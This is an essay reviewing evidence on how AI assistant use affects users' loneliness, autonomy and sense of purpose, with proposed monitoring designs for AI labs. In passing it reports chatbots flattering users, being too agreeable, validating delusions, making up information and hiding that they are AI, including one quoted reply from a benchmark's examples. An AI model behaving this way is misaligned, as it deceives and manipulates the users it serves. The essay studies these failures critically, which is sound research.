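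In the Facebook experiment, compliance differed by 0.87 between the groups and complying had an effect of 0.060 SD, so being assigned to abstain had an effect of about 0.052 SD. The 0.060 SD estimate would be biased if the extra $125 affected people's mood directly, and it applies only to people whom the payment persuaded to abstain.

An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD without Facebook and by 0.041 SD without Instagram, although the Instagram result was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. For comparison, psychological interventions such as mindfulness improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average.

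These experiments mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, which affects how to interpret the results. Participants spent 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but only nine fewer on their phones, and giving up Instagram did not reduce total phone use at all. A study of AI likewise needs to record what replaced it, because a search engine and a colleague are very different substitutes.

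Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) note in *Am I Happier Without You?* that earlier trials of social media breaks had mixed results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* describes a review in which five of seven trials found a reduction in depression. The length of the break may matter, since *Causal effects of social media use* cites a meta-analysis suggesting that benefits take at least two weeks to appear. Allcott and colleagues compared their own results with those of seven earlier trials, which had an average effect of 0.11 SD. The largest effect, 0.47 SD, came from a study of only 140 people. The much larger Facebook and Instagram experiments found smaller effects, which is a reason for caution about the first estimates for AI.

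Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if there had been no experiment, by comparing different users and by following the same users over time. Both methods gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Panel studies of AI could be biased in the same way, which is a good reason to pay for an experiment.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the design to AI assistants. Between May and July 2026 they studied 625 people in the United States who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. They paid both groups at a rate of $40 a week for abstaining ($80 for 14 days and $5.71 for one day), plus up to $22.25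 for answering surveys.

These participants mostly used AI as an assistant rather than a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. For other assistants on a phone, the researchers had to rely on participants to report their own use. Among those who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group had fully complied.

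The table shows the effects of assignment to the longer break, in SD units. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10* | −0.16* |
| In-person interactions | +0.18* | Not measured |
| Social support | +0.10* | Not measured |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Not measured |
| Competence | No significant difference | +0.18* |
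| Autonomy | No significant difference | +0.18* |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | +0.08 |
| Broader well-being | No significant difference | +0.07 |

In daily surveys, the 14-day group also reported more social interactions (0.15 SD), and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The gap in time spent socialising widened too, though the average difference over the whole period was not significant (*p* = .077). Time spent working did not differ.

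Some participants explained the change in their own words. About 8% of the 14-day group's answers mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Chow and colleagues had found only that people intended to do this in imagined situations. Of all the answers, 41.5% described better social interactions, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. The researchers analysed these answers only for the 14-day group, so we don't know how many people in the other group also noticed an improvement.

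Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the effect did not depend on how long they used AI each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since people chose when to open their accounts.

The effect on loneliness is the best-supported result. The researchers had predicted it, and it appeared both during the break and afterwards. They departed from their registered plan by analysing all the survey waves together instead of only the first and last, but an analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

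### Is this divergence?

At follow-up, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and autonomous than the comparison group, but their mood and broader well-being did not differ significantly. AI use could have been leaving these two psychological needs less fulfilled without making people less satisfied overall, which would resemble Dana's case. But the experiment doesn't meet the three conditions for divergence.

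The study doesn't report purpose separately among its main outcomes. It measures competence and autonomy with the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS). These may change before purpose does, but someone can feel capable and free without knowing what to aim for.

It's also unclear whether the effects on needs and satisfaction differ. The *p*-values imply a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.30 SD for competence and −0.06 to 0.19 SD for broader well-being. The two estimates differ by 0.12 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.13 SD if the scores correlate at .50 and about 0.10 SD if they correlate at .70. The difference is statistically significant only in the second case. Zhao and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could test this directly.

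The well-being interval includes improvements of up to 0.19 SD from giving up AI, so AI use may also have been lowering satisfaction by much more than the 0.05 SD suggested earlier as the smallest loss that matters.

It is also puzzling that the differences in competence and autonomy were not significant at the end of the break, when the groups' AI use had differed most, but became significant two weeks later, when both groups could use AI again. Researchers would have to test the change between the two surveys to establish that the effects grew.

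### Other explanations for the rise in competence and autonomy

If the effects did grow, it may be because people regained skills during the break but also missed the tool. A programmer might have relearned how to find her own mistakes while feeling slow without AI. Feeling slow could have offset the gain in her sense of competence until the AI came back. In that case, AI use had been weakening that sense of competence. But she might instead have felt capable only because work seemed easy again after two difficult weeks, and that feeling would soon fade.

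Finishing the break could itself have been an achievement. The 14-day group had resisted temptation for two weeks and earned $80 for it, while the one-day group had hardly been tested. People who have just shown they can control a habit may well feel more competent and more in charge of their lives, whatever the habit was. The money is a less likely explanation, since it would probably improve mood at least as much.

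*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against the self-control explanation. The researchers randomly assigned students to restrict their smartphone use, social media use, water use or nothing for about eight days, and analysed answers from 338 of them. Students who restricted their smartphones reported more autonomy and competence than the comparison groups, including the one that restricted water. Restricting social media brought few benefits and possibly more negative emotion. If self-control alone were enough, equally hard restrictions should have had similar effects. But the researchers excluded people who said they had not followed their instructions, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they restricted.

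Participants' expectations may also have affected the results. Everyone knew how long they had to abstain, and the one-day break could only partly hide the purpose of the study. People who already suspected that AI was bad for them may have been more likely to join and to report an improvement. Of the 7,900 people screened, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone like Dana, who would have to write her funding applications without help, might have refused.

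The break may have changed how people saw themselves. At follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group (−0.43 SD), but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in the groups' ChatGPT use. The records are noisy and don't cover other assistants, so the reports could still be accurate. But if people exaggerated how far they had cut down, they may also have exaggerated how autonomous they had become.

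Dropout is another concern. At the end of the two weeks, 85.9% of the 14-day group and 74.3% of the one-day group completed the survey, perhaps because the 14-day group had more money at stake. By the follow-up, 233 people remained in the 14-day group (76% of those originally assigned) and 209 in the one-day group (66%). If busy, confident people were especially likely to leave the one-day group, that group would look less competent than it was.

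To test how much uneven dropout could matter, Allcott and colleagues removed enough people from the group with less dropout to equalise the response rates, once by taking out the highest scorers and once by taking out the lowest. In the Facebook experiment, where response rates differed by only about two percentage points, the improvement in the mood index held in the worst case. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, the method would remove about 14% of the 14-day group. If scores follow a bell curve and people's first and later scores correlate at .70, removing the highest scorers would lower the estimate by about 0.18 SD, which is the whole effect on competence. Dropout that selective is unlikely, and weighting the end-of-break estimates to allow for dropout gave results similar to the main ones. Still, missing answers could account for a good part of the gain.

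The study was also designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys and adjustment for starting scores made its estimates somewhat more precise than that target implies, but small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. For example, an estimate for competence at follow-up had to exceed about 0.12 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice the true effect. After correction for multiple tests, the result for competence was reasonably clear (*Q* = .022), but the result for autonomy was on the threshold of significance (*Q* = .050).

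### A replication that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would randomly assign established users to give up AI for one day, 14 days or 28 days, or to give up online shopping for 14 days using the same blocking software. Everyone should agree to all four possibilities before being assigned, so that the groups contain the same kinds of people.

The shopping group tests the effect of self-control. A pilot should check that people find giving up shopping about as hard as giving up AI. If they don't, the researchers should choose something else, such as sweets. The substitute shouldn't be beneficial in itself. *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone* compared using a phone for an hour less each day with exercising for half an hour more. That comparison is useful for choosing between two health programmes but less so here, because exercise can itself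 improve well-being.

The researchers should pay all four groups the same total, mostly after the last survey, so that everyone has the same reason to stay in the study. They should survey people before the break, on days 14, 28 and 42, and after three months. The main comparison would be between the groups' competence on day 28, just before the 28-day group gets AI back.

| Explanation | 14 days without AI | 28 days without AI | 14 days without shopping |
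|---|---|---|---|
| People gradually regain confidence without AI | Higher | At least as high | No change |
| The gain appears only once AI returns | Higher | No change until after day 28 | No change |
| Completing a test of self-control raises competence | Higher | Higher once the test is over | Higher |
| Chance or uneven dropout caused the original result | No change | No change | No change |

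The entries show competence on day 28 relative to the one-day group. More than one explanation could be partly right, and then the sizes of the differences would matter. If the gain appears only once AI returns, the researchers would need to distinguish regained skill from temporary relief. They could give people a writing or planning task without AI before the break and three months later. Regained skill should improve performance on the task, whereas relief should not and would probably have faded by then.

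The surveys should measure purpose, life satisfaction, mood and product satisfaction as well as the three needs. All participants should report how many people they turned to for help that week and, before the break, what effect they expect it to have. If only people who expected to benefit felt more competent, expectations would be a likely explanation. Participants should also report any use of other assistants or of AI built into search engines and office software, since a list of blocked websites may not cover these.

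About 800 people per group would have to finish the experiment for it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.10 SD effect on competence, if first and later scores correlate at .70. Testing for divergence would require a larger sample. If satisfaction doesn't change, ruling out that AI use lowers it by 0.05 SD or more would take about 3,200 people in each of the 14-day AI and one-day groups.

Even in an experiment of that size, participants' colleagues would still have their own AI assistants. Researchers would have to take AI away from Dana's whole office to find out whether her colleagues would start bringing her their drafts again.

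## Inferring effects from conversations and from tests of the model

Few users will give up AI for a month so that researchers can measure the effect, and surveys miss people who don't respond. But an AI company already has its users' conversations, and software can classify millions of them without employees reading them. The company can also send a new model thousands of test messages and score its replies before release. Both methods are cheap and require no effort from users. However, neither measures users' sense of purpose, because both cover only what people type and what the model writes back.

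On a typical afternoon, Dana pastes a funder's guidelines into her assistant and asks for a draft, then changes two sentences and thanks the assistant. Anyone reading the transcript would see that she is satisfied, but not what she has lost.

### Risky conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* is the most detailed search of conversation logs for harm to users' autonomy. It covers about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion.

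A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe". The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Moderate rate | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
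| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

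The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. Some people had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

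To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Riskier conversations received above-average approval for all three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted on distorted value judgements or on advice that didn't fit their values. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations above average, which makes sense because someone who believes a falsehood has no reason to complain about it.

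The fall in approval doesn't show that users generally give poor ratings to advice that has harmed them. The classifier identifies a distorted action partly by the user's regret, and people who express regret will naturally give poor ratings. The result for value judgements is even weaker evidence. The researchers found no confirmed example while developing that classifier, and it flagged nothing in the main sample, so the approval rate is based on flags in the rated conversations that nobody had validated against a known case.

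Users' approval could still affect how companies train their models. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and helps to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model therefore did little to discourage such replies, but it did not favour them as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest.

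In a small human check of the main classifiers, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

It is also unclear how many people have these conversations. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether those with severe potential for distorted beliefs are spread fairly evenly across users or concentrated among a few people who return to the same delusion every day. If they were spread evenly, more than half of people who have three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have at least one in a year. If they were concentrated, hardly anyone outside that small group would have one.

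That separation also makes a slow decline like Dana's almost impossible to detect. Asking for a list of priorities once is harmless, and it matters only because she has done it every Monday for eight months. The study's definition of disempowerment also excludes most of what she has lost, because it counts a loss of skill only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. The rating for value judgements comes closest to measuring autonomy, which is different from a sense of purpose.

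### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

A company that classifies users' conversations can survey the same users to help interpret the classifications. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions with a survey of more than 4,000 users. It appeared alongside the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab.

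The classifiers found no signs of empathy, affection or support in the vast majority of conversations. Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had emotional exchanges in a large share of their conversations. In the survey, members of that group were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend, which is some evidence that the classifiers detected something users would recognise.

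But the survey linked conversations to people's feelings about ChatGPT, which are weak evidence of how their lives were going. The same design would be much more useful with questions about purpose, competence and being needed. Emotional conversations were rare, but that isn't reassuring, because Dana could lose her sense of direction even if she used an assistant only for drafting and planning.

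OpenAI also warns that effects in a small group may not show up in platform averages. If 1% of users lost 0.50 SD of purpose and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.005 SD. A company would have to sample those users separately to detect the loss, and conversation logs are a good way to find them if their conversations differ from other people's.

### What companion users write elsewhere

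Public posts show people when they aren't talking to the chatbot, and may date from before they started using it. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such posts in a quasi-experiment, a study that imitates a trial without assigning anyone at random. They identified Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and compared those users' posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

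One comparison group posted in forums about Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, and another in forums about films and cute animals. The researchers grouped people with similar posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users and more than 12,000 others. They then tested whether the Replika users' language had changed differently from the others'. As with panels, this comparison can't rule out that a difference came from events that affected only one group.

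Software trained on posts from forums about loneliness and suicide estimated how often people used similar language. Relative to the two comparison groups, loneliness language among Replika users increased by 106% and 63%, and language about suicidal thoughts by 28% and 38%. These percentages are large because such posts are rare; the differences were between 0.12 and 0.19 standard deviations. By the study's figures, most of the gap in loneliness language arose because it became less common in the comparison groups, while it barely changed among Replika users.

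Several things besides harm from the companion could explain these findings. People may join a Replika forum after a bereavement or break-up, which would also change what they write. The date of someone's first post isn't necessarily when they started using the app. Loneliness is also a common subject in these forums, so new members may write about it more without feeling it more. And in February 2023, early in the period the researchers studied, Replika abruptly removed erotic role play, which upset many users, so some of the distress could have been about losing a companion they liked.

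Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 15 companion users. One said that Replika had taught her to stop rushing her decisions. Counting lonely posts would not detect this gain in autonomy. The Reddit analysis did not measure purpose either, which raises the question of whether software could estimate it from text.

### Estimating well-being from text

The best results come from asking people about their well-being and letting them answer in their own words. *Beyond rating scales* cites a study of 608 people in which a language model scored such answers, and its scores correlated at .85 with ordinary rating scales. This method replaces only the rating scale, so researchers still have to ask people questions.

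Even then, autonomy is harder to estimate than satisfaction. In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, people described their life satisfaction and autonomy in writing and completed questionnaires on both. GPT-4's estimates from the descriptions correlated with the questionnaire scores at .75 for life satisfaction but only .49 for autonomy. Answers about satisfaction tended to share themes such as positive emotion and social life, whereas people described autonomy in more individual ways. Text may therefore work least well for aspects of well-being other than satisfaction, which are what a study of divergence most needs to measure.

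This difference could cause a study to miss a real loss of autonomy. If AI use lowered both satisfaction and autonomy by 0.10 SD, and the estimates responded in proportion to those correlations, satisfaction would appear to fall by 0.075 SD and autonomy by 0.049 SD. Detecting the fall in autonomy would take about four times as many people as it would with a perfect measure (1 / .49²), while satisfaction would need fewer than twice as many.

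Predictions of well-being are much less accurate when nobody has asked people how they are. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness with social media text* (Bonner, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the Facebook posts of 2,644 American workers predicted their questionnaire scores. The predictions correlated at .29 with meaning and .27 with happiness, so meaning was no harder to predict. However, adding the posts did not improve predictions based on age, gender, income and education.

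The meaning scale in that study also measured almost nothing beyond a general tendency to describe life positively, so we can infer little about purpose in particular from the .29. Chatbot logs are probably more like Facebook posts than like answers to a psychologist's question. They may reveal even less than Facebook posts, since many messages are just instructions.

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026), in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, had 12 language models estimate people's scores on Ryff's well-being scales, which include purpose. The models used transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about a day in the COVID-19 lockdown. The best model's estimates of the total score correlated at .44 with people's questionnaire scores. The correlation of up to .8 emphasised in the abstract leaves out the people whose scores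 the models predicted worst. A lab couldn't exclude such users, because it wouldn't know which estimates were wrong.

All 12 models also underestimated people's well-being on average, by between 5 and 38 points on a scale from 18 to 126. A company that relied on such estimates could mistake users who were fine for users in serious trouble. The size of the error may also vary between countries. *Simulating human well being with large language models*, which tested estimates of life satisfaction for 64,000 people in 64 countries, found the largest errors in countries that were underrepresented in the data.

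These studies all compare different people, so they don't show whether the estimate for one person would fall if that person's sense of purpose fell. AI use may also change how people write without changing how they feel. After eight months, Dana types short commands instead of explaining her reasoning, and the assistant polishes her emails. Software could mistake the short commands for a loss of interest in her work and the polished emails for growing confidence.

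### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is truly harmful, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among a million conversations, it would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. It would also flag 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. The share of flags that are right is

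900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

So about 11 out of 12 flags would be wrong. The table shows how this share changes if sensitivity stays at 90%.

| Harmful conversations per 1,000 | Specificity | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 8% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 90% |
| 80 | 99% | 89% |

The last row uses roughly the rate of moderate or severe potential that Anthropic's classifiers found in conversations about relationships. The same classifier can be reliable for those conversations and almost useless across all conversations, so companies should check its accuracy separately for each topic.

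Rare cases are also hard to count. In the first example, the classifier flags 10,890 conversations, nearly 11 times the number of harmful ones. A company could subtract the false alarms it expects, but it would need to know the specificity very precisely. If the specificity were actually 98.9% instead of 99%, the company would expect 10,989 false alarms, more than the total number of flags. To estimate specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations.

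Trends are easy to miss for the same reason. If harmful conversations doubled to two in 1,000, the number of flags would rise by only 8%. A small change in how people write or in the classifier could easily produce the same rise.

Anthropic's classifiers must have a far lower false-alarm rate than the one in this example. They rated only 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential for distorted beliefs, so false alarms can't have exceeded that share. But all of those severe ratings could still be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule that out. Human reviewers would have to read a good number of the flagged conversations, with users' permission, to find out how many were rated correctly.

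Even better classifiers would not show how a user's life is going, because they assess only conversations. A correct flag for distorted value judgements means that someone let a chatbot judge right and wrong on their behalf. That person may still have a strong sense of purpose, and someone whose conversations are never flagged may have lost theirs. Flags are more useful as early warnings that help a company decide where to ask further questions.

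### Testing the model instead of the user

Benchmarks are a step further removed from users' lives, because they test how a model replies to a fixed set of messages. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven topics, including meaning and purpose, relationships and faith. Each topic gets three scores out of 100. The first is the share of factual questions the model answers correctly. The second is AI judges' rating of the model's advice on that topic. The third is the judges' rating of how well its answers on other topics serve this one, such as whether advice about retirement savings mentions talking to one's family.

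The benchmark combines the scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 68, 60 and 69 for meaning, which gives

(68 × 60 × 69)^(1/3) = 66

Its overall score, the geometric mean across the seven topics, was 72. That was the highest of the 28 models tested in 2025, but below the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

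The factual questions about meaning come from a philosophy test, and the requests for advice are questions from the same test that a language model rewrote as personal ones. A high score therefore shows that a model knows some philosophy and can give advice that another model approves of. Dana's assistant could explain Aristotle's view of the good life perfectly and still plan her week instead of leaving that to her.

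The benchmark may reward behaviour that other researchers consider risky. Its judges assess whether advice is actionable and give the minimum score to an answer that defers instead of responding. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, treat step-by-step plans for personal decisions as a sign that users may be letting the AI direct their actions. If someone asks whether to leave a job, a detailed plan for resigning could score well on the benchmark and also be flagged by the classifiers. Which assessment is better depends on whether the person had already decided to leave.

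*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots follow a code of conduct, which is narrower than its name suggests. The researchers wrote the code with input from psychologists and safety practitioners. Its rules forbid a chatbot from hiding that it is an AI, claiming human experiences, flattering users, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships or prolonging conversations unnecessarily. An informed adult can override a rule, for instance by asking for role play.

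The benchmark has 969 opening messages, of which 322 are real messages to ChatGPT and 647 are rewrites by AI models. Each message comes with one or more rules that a reply might break, making 3,147 checks in all. Claude Opus 4.6 judges every reply, and a model's score is the share of checks it fails. On the benchmark's website, Huang and colleagues show replies to a user who wrote that the chatbot was their first thought every morning. Grok 4's reply, that the user held a special place in its heart, failed six checks. A Claude model replied that it was an AI and had no heart or mornings.

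Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest failure rate, 13.8%, although 19 months earlier Grok-3 had the highest, 67.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% of checks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, though both do better than Grok-4.7 on general tests. Across models, the most common failures were not disclosing that they were AI and presenting themselves as a replacement for human relationships, each at 63%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no difference.

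Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026, so a company could have trained later models on them. To guard against this, they withheld 229 longer conversations. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also had the lowest failure rates on these, at 20.1% and 24.0%, so their improvement is not due only to training on the published messages.

The benchmark includes a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it, so these rates, including Grok-4.7's 13.8%, don't measure how often models break rules in everyday use. Huang and colleagues say that a violation marks behaviour that earlier research links to risk, so a violation doesn't mean that anyone was harmed.

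The trials described earlier support some of the rules better than others. Ibrahim and colleagues' results give some support to the rule against deferring to users. Kirk and colleagues' trial more directly tests the rules against expressing emotions and claiming human experiences, because their warmer chatbots did both. Warmth increased attachment but had little measurable effect on emotional or social health, so users of a chatbot that scores better on these rules might become less attached to it without any measurable gain in well-being.

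Most of the rules also concern how a chatbot presents itself, which matters more for companions than for assistants. Dana's assistant could be honest, modest and brief enough to pass all 3,147 checks while taking over the parts of her job that gave her a sense of direction. To find out whether the benchmark predicts anything about purpose, researchers would have to randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot with different failure rates and ask them about their lives some months later.

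## A monitoring programme a lab could run

An AI company is well placed to combine these methods. It can survey millions of people, and it often randomly assigns users to different versions of its product. So far, labs have published far more about how people use their products than about how those people's lives are going.

### What labs measure now

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company said it was improving how it measured "real-world usefulness over the long term", and that it cared more about whether people did what they came for than about how long they stayed. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects people ChatGPT helps to keep subscribing. Dana would count as a success on all of these measures, because she gets her drafts written, comes back every day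 and renews her subscription.

OpenAI (2026) has since launched Signals, a public set of figures on who uses ChatGPT and for what, which it promises to update quarterly. OpenAI sorts messages by whether the user is asking for information or advice, having ChatGPT do a task, or expressing something. A shift from asking to having ChatGPT do tasks might mean that people were handing over more of their work, but Signals does not measure well-being, so we couldn't tell from it whether they were worse off.

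Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) comes much closer to monitoring people's lives. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage records. It scored life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, of these, only capability fell, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24.

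Life satisfaction held steady while people's sense of capability fell, which looks like mild divergence, but confirming that would require a test showing that the two changes differed. The study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so the fall may have had another cause. For example, many young people start courses or jobs in September, which could make them feel less capable. Changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall.

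The study also had no score for purpose. Anthropic wrote its own questions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) gives their alphas as .60 to .69, below the level researchers usually want. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said Anthropic could fairly easily have used validated measures.

虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that 15% of the 535 people interviewed about their skills described a skill that had got worse. Yet these people did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than the others did. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what AI can do as part of what they can do. If so, an item like "I feel capable at what I do" could miss a real loss of skill. After all the questions about life, a lab that copies the design could ask how confident people would feel doing their usual work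 without AI. Giving some of them a short task to do without it would be better still.

Anthropic also lets users monitor themselves. In July 2026 it launched Reflect, a dashboard showing people how they use Claude. *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* (Bonifacic, 2026) likens it to a mix of Spotify Wrapped and a phone's screen-time tool. *Дзеркало звичок. У Claude з’явилася функція Reflect із персональною статистикою користування* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Reflect sometimes prompts users to say what they want to keep doing themselves, even if Claude would do it faster. Dana might have answered that she wanted to set her own priorities for the week. Anthropic says it does not use Reflect's data for other purposes, which protects users but also means the company can't learn from Reflect how they are doing.

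### What the law requires

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and how they stop the chatbot from discussing suicide with users.

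These reports will contain no information about users' sense of purpose, and the law does not allow operators to add anything to them. Even the referral count will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if detection improved or if the product became more popular. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would also have required regular independent audits, but only of compliance with the bill.

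The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It may therefore cover a general-purpose assistant that people also confide in. But an operator could comply with every provision without knowing whether its users were losing their sense of purpose, so a lab that wants to know will have to measure it voluntarily.

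### Five methods, roughly in order of cost

The costs below are rough estimates for the United States and exclude staff costs. They use the participant pay rate from CloudResearch's *How OpenAI Ran a Month-Long Study with a Thousand Participants*, which describes recruitment for OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial. Participants who finished the trial earned $100 for a little over 200 minutes, or about 50 cents a minute, and more than 80% stayed to the end.

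| Method | What it can detect | Rough cost | Privacy burden | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to a random sample of users | Changes in average purpose; groups with low scores | $40,000 a year | Low, because answers need no link to conversations | Who chooses to answer |
| Consenting panel with usage records | Slow changes within people, and the kinds of use that precede them | $240,000 a year | High, because it links answers to behaviour | Who joins and who drops out |
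| Versions released at random | Effects of one version compared with another | Running two versions for months | Moderate if the panel supplies the answers | Misses effects that all versions share |
| Conversation classifiers | Sudden changes in how people use AI | Computing and trained reviewers | Low for totals, high for individual histories | Covers only what people type |
| Abstention trial run by outsiders | Effects of using AI compared with not using it | $650,000 a trial | High, because software checks for AI use | Only people willing to give up AI take part |

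The cheapest method is to invite a new random sample of account holders each quarter to answer four questions: the two purpose items from the short set, one question on life satisfaction and one on satisfaction with the product. Answering them takes about half a minute. The lab should send invitations by email so that they also reach people who have stopped using the product.

A lab can easily reach enough people. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. But these users had accepted an open invitation to talk about AI, so they may have had stronger views than other users.

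The same problem affects a random sample if few people answer. Suppose that half of users score 0.5 SD above average on purpose and the other half 0.5 SD below it. If 5% of each half respond, the survey gets the average right. If the response rate among the low scorers then falls to 4%, the measured average rises by 0.056 SD although nobody's sense of purpose has changed. Inviting more people would not correct this error. The lab could instead pick 1,000 non-respondents at random each quarter, offer them $10 to answer, and compare their scores with those of the original respondents. This follow-up accounts for the $40,000 in the table.

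The panel would start with about 10,000 people, who would answer the long set of questions four times a year. Each survey would take 12 minutes and pay $6. The panel should improve on Anthropic's study by measuring purpose, using validated questions, and including people who use little AI or have switched to a rival. Four surveys a year would also let researchers compare each September with the previous one.

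The researchers wouldn't need to see anyone's conversations. An automated system could give them weekly totals, such as hours of use and the share spent on planning, with a random code in place of each person's name. In its 2025 analysis, OpenAI similarly kept classifications of the conversations but none of their content. If a participant has an account through work, the lab must also ensure that the employer can't see their answers or find out whether they joined.

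A lab could use the panel to learn more from features that the company already releases gradually. It could give a new feature to a random half of the members six months before the rest. It would then compare everyone in the two halves, including people who had left the product.

Reflect would be a good candidate for such a test, because its question about what people want to keep doing themselves might protect their autonomy. But many people who are offered a dashboard never open it. If 30% opened Reflect and their sense of purpose improved by 0.10 SD, the average effect among everyone offered it would be 0.03 SD. Detecting that would take about 8,900 people in each group, so a lab might have to test features that most people use instead.

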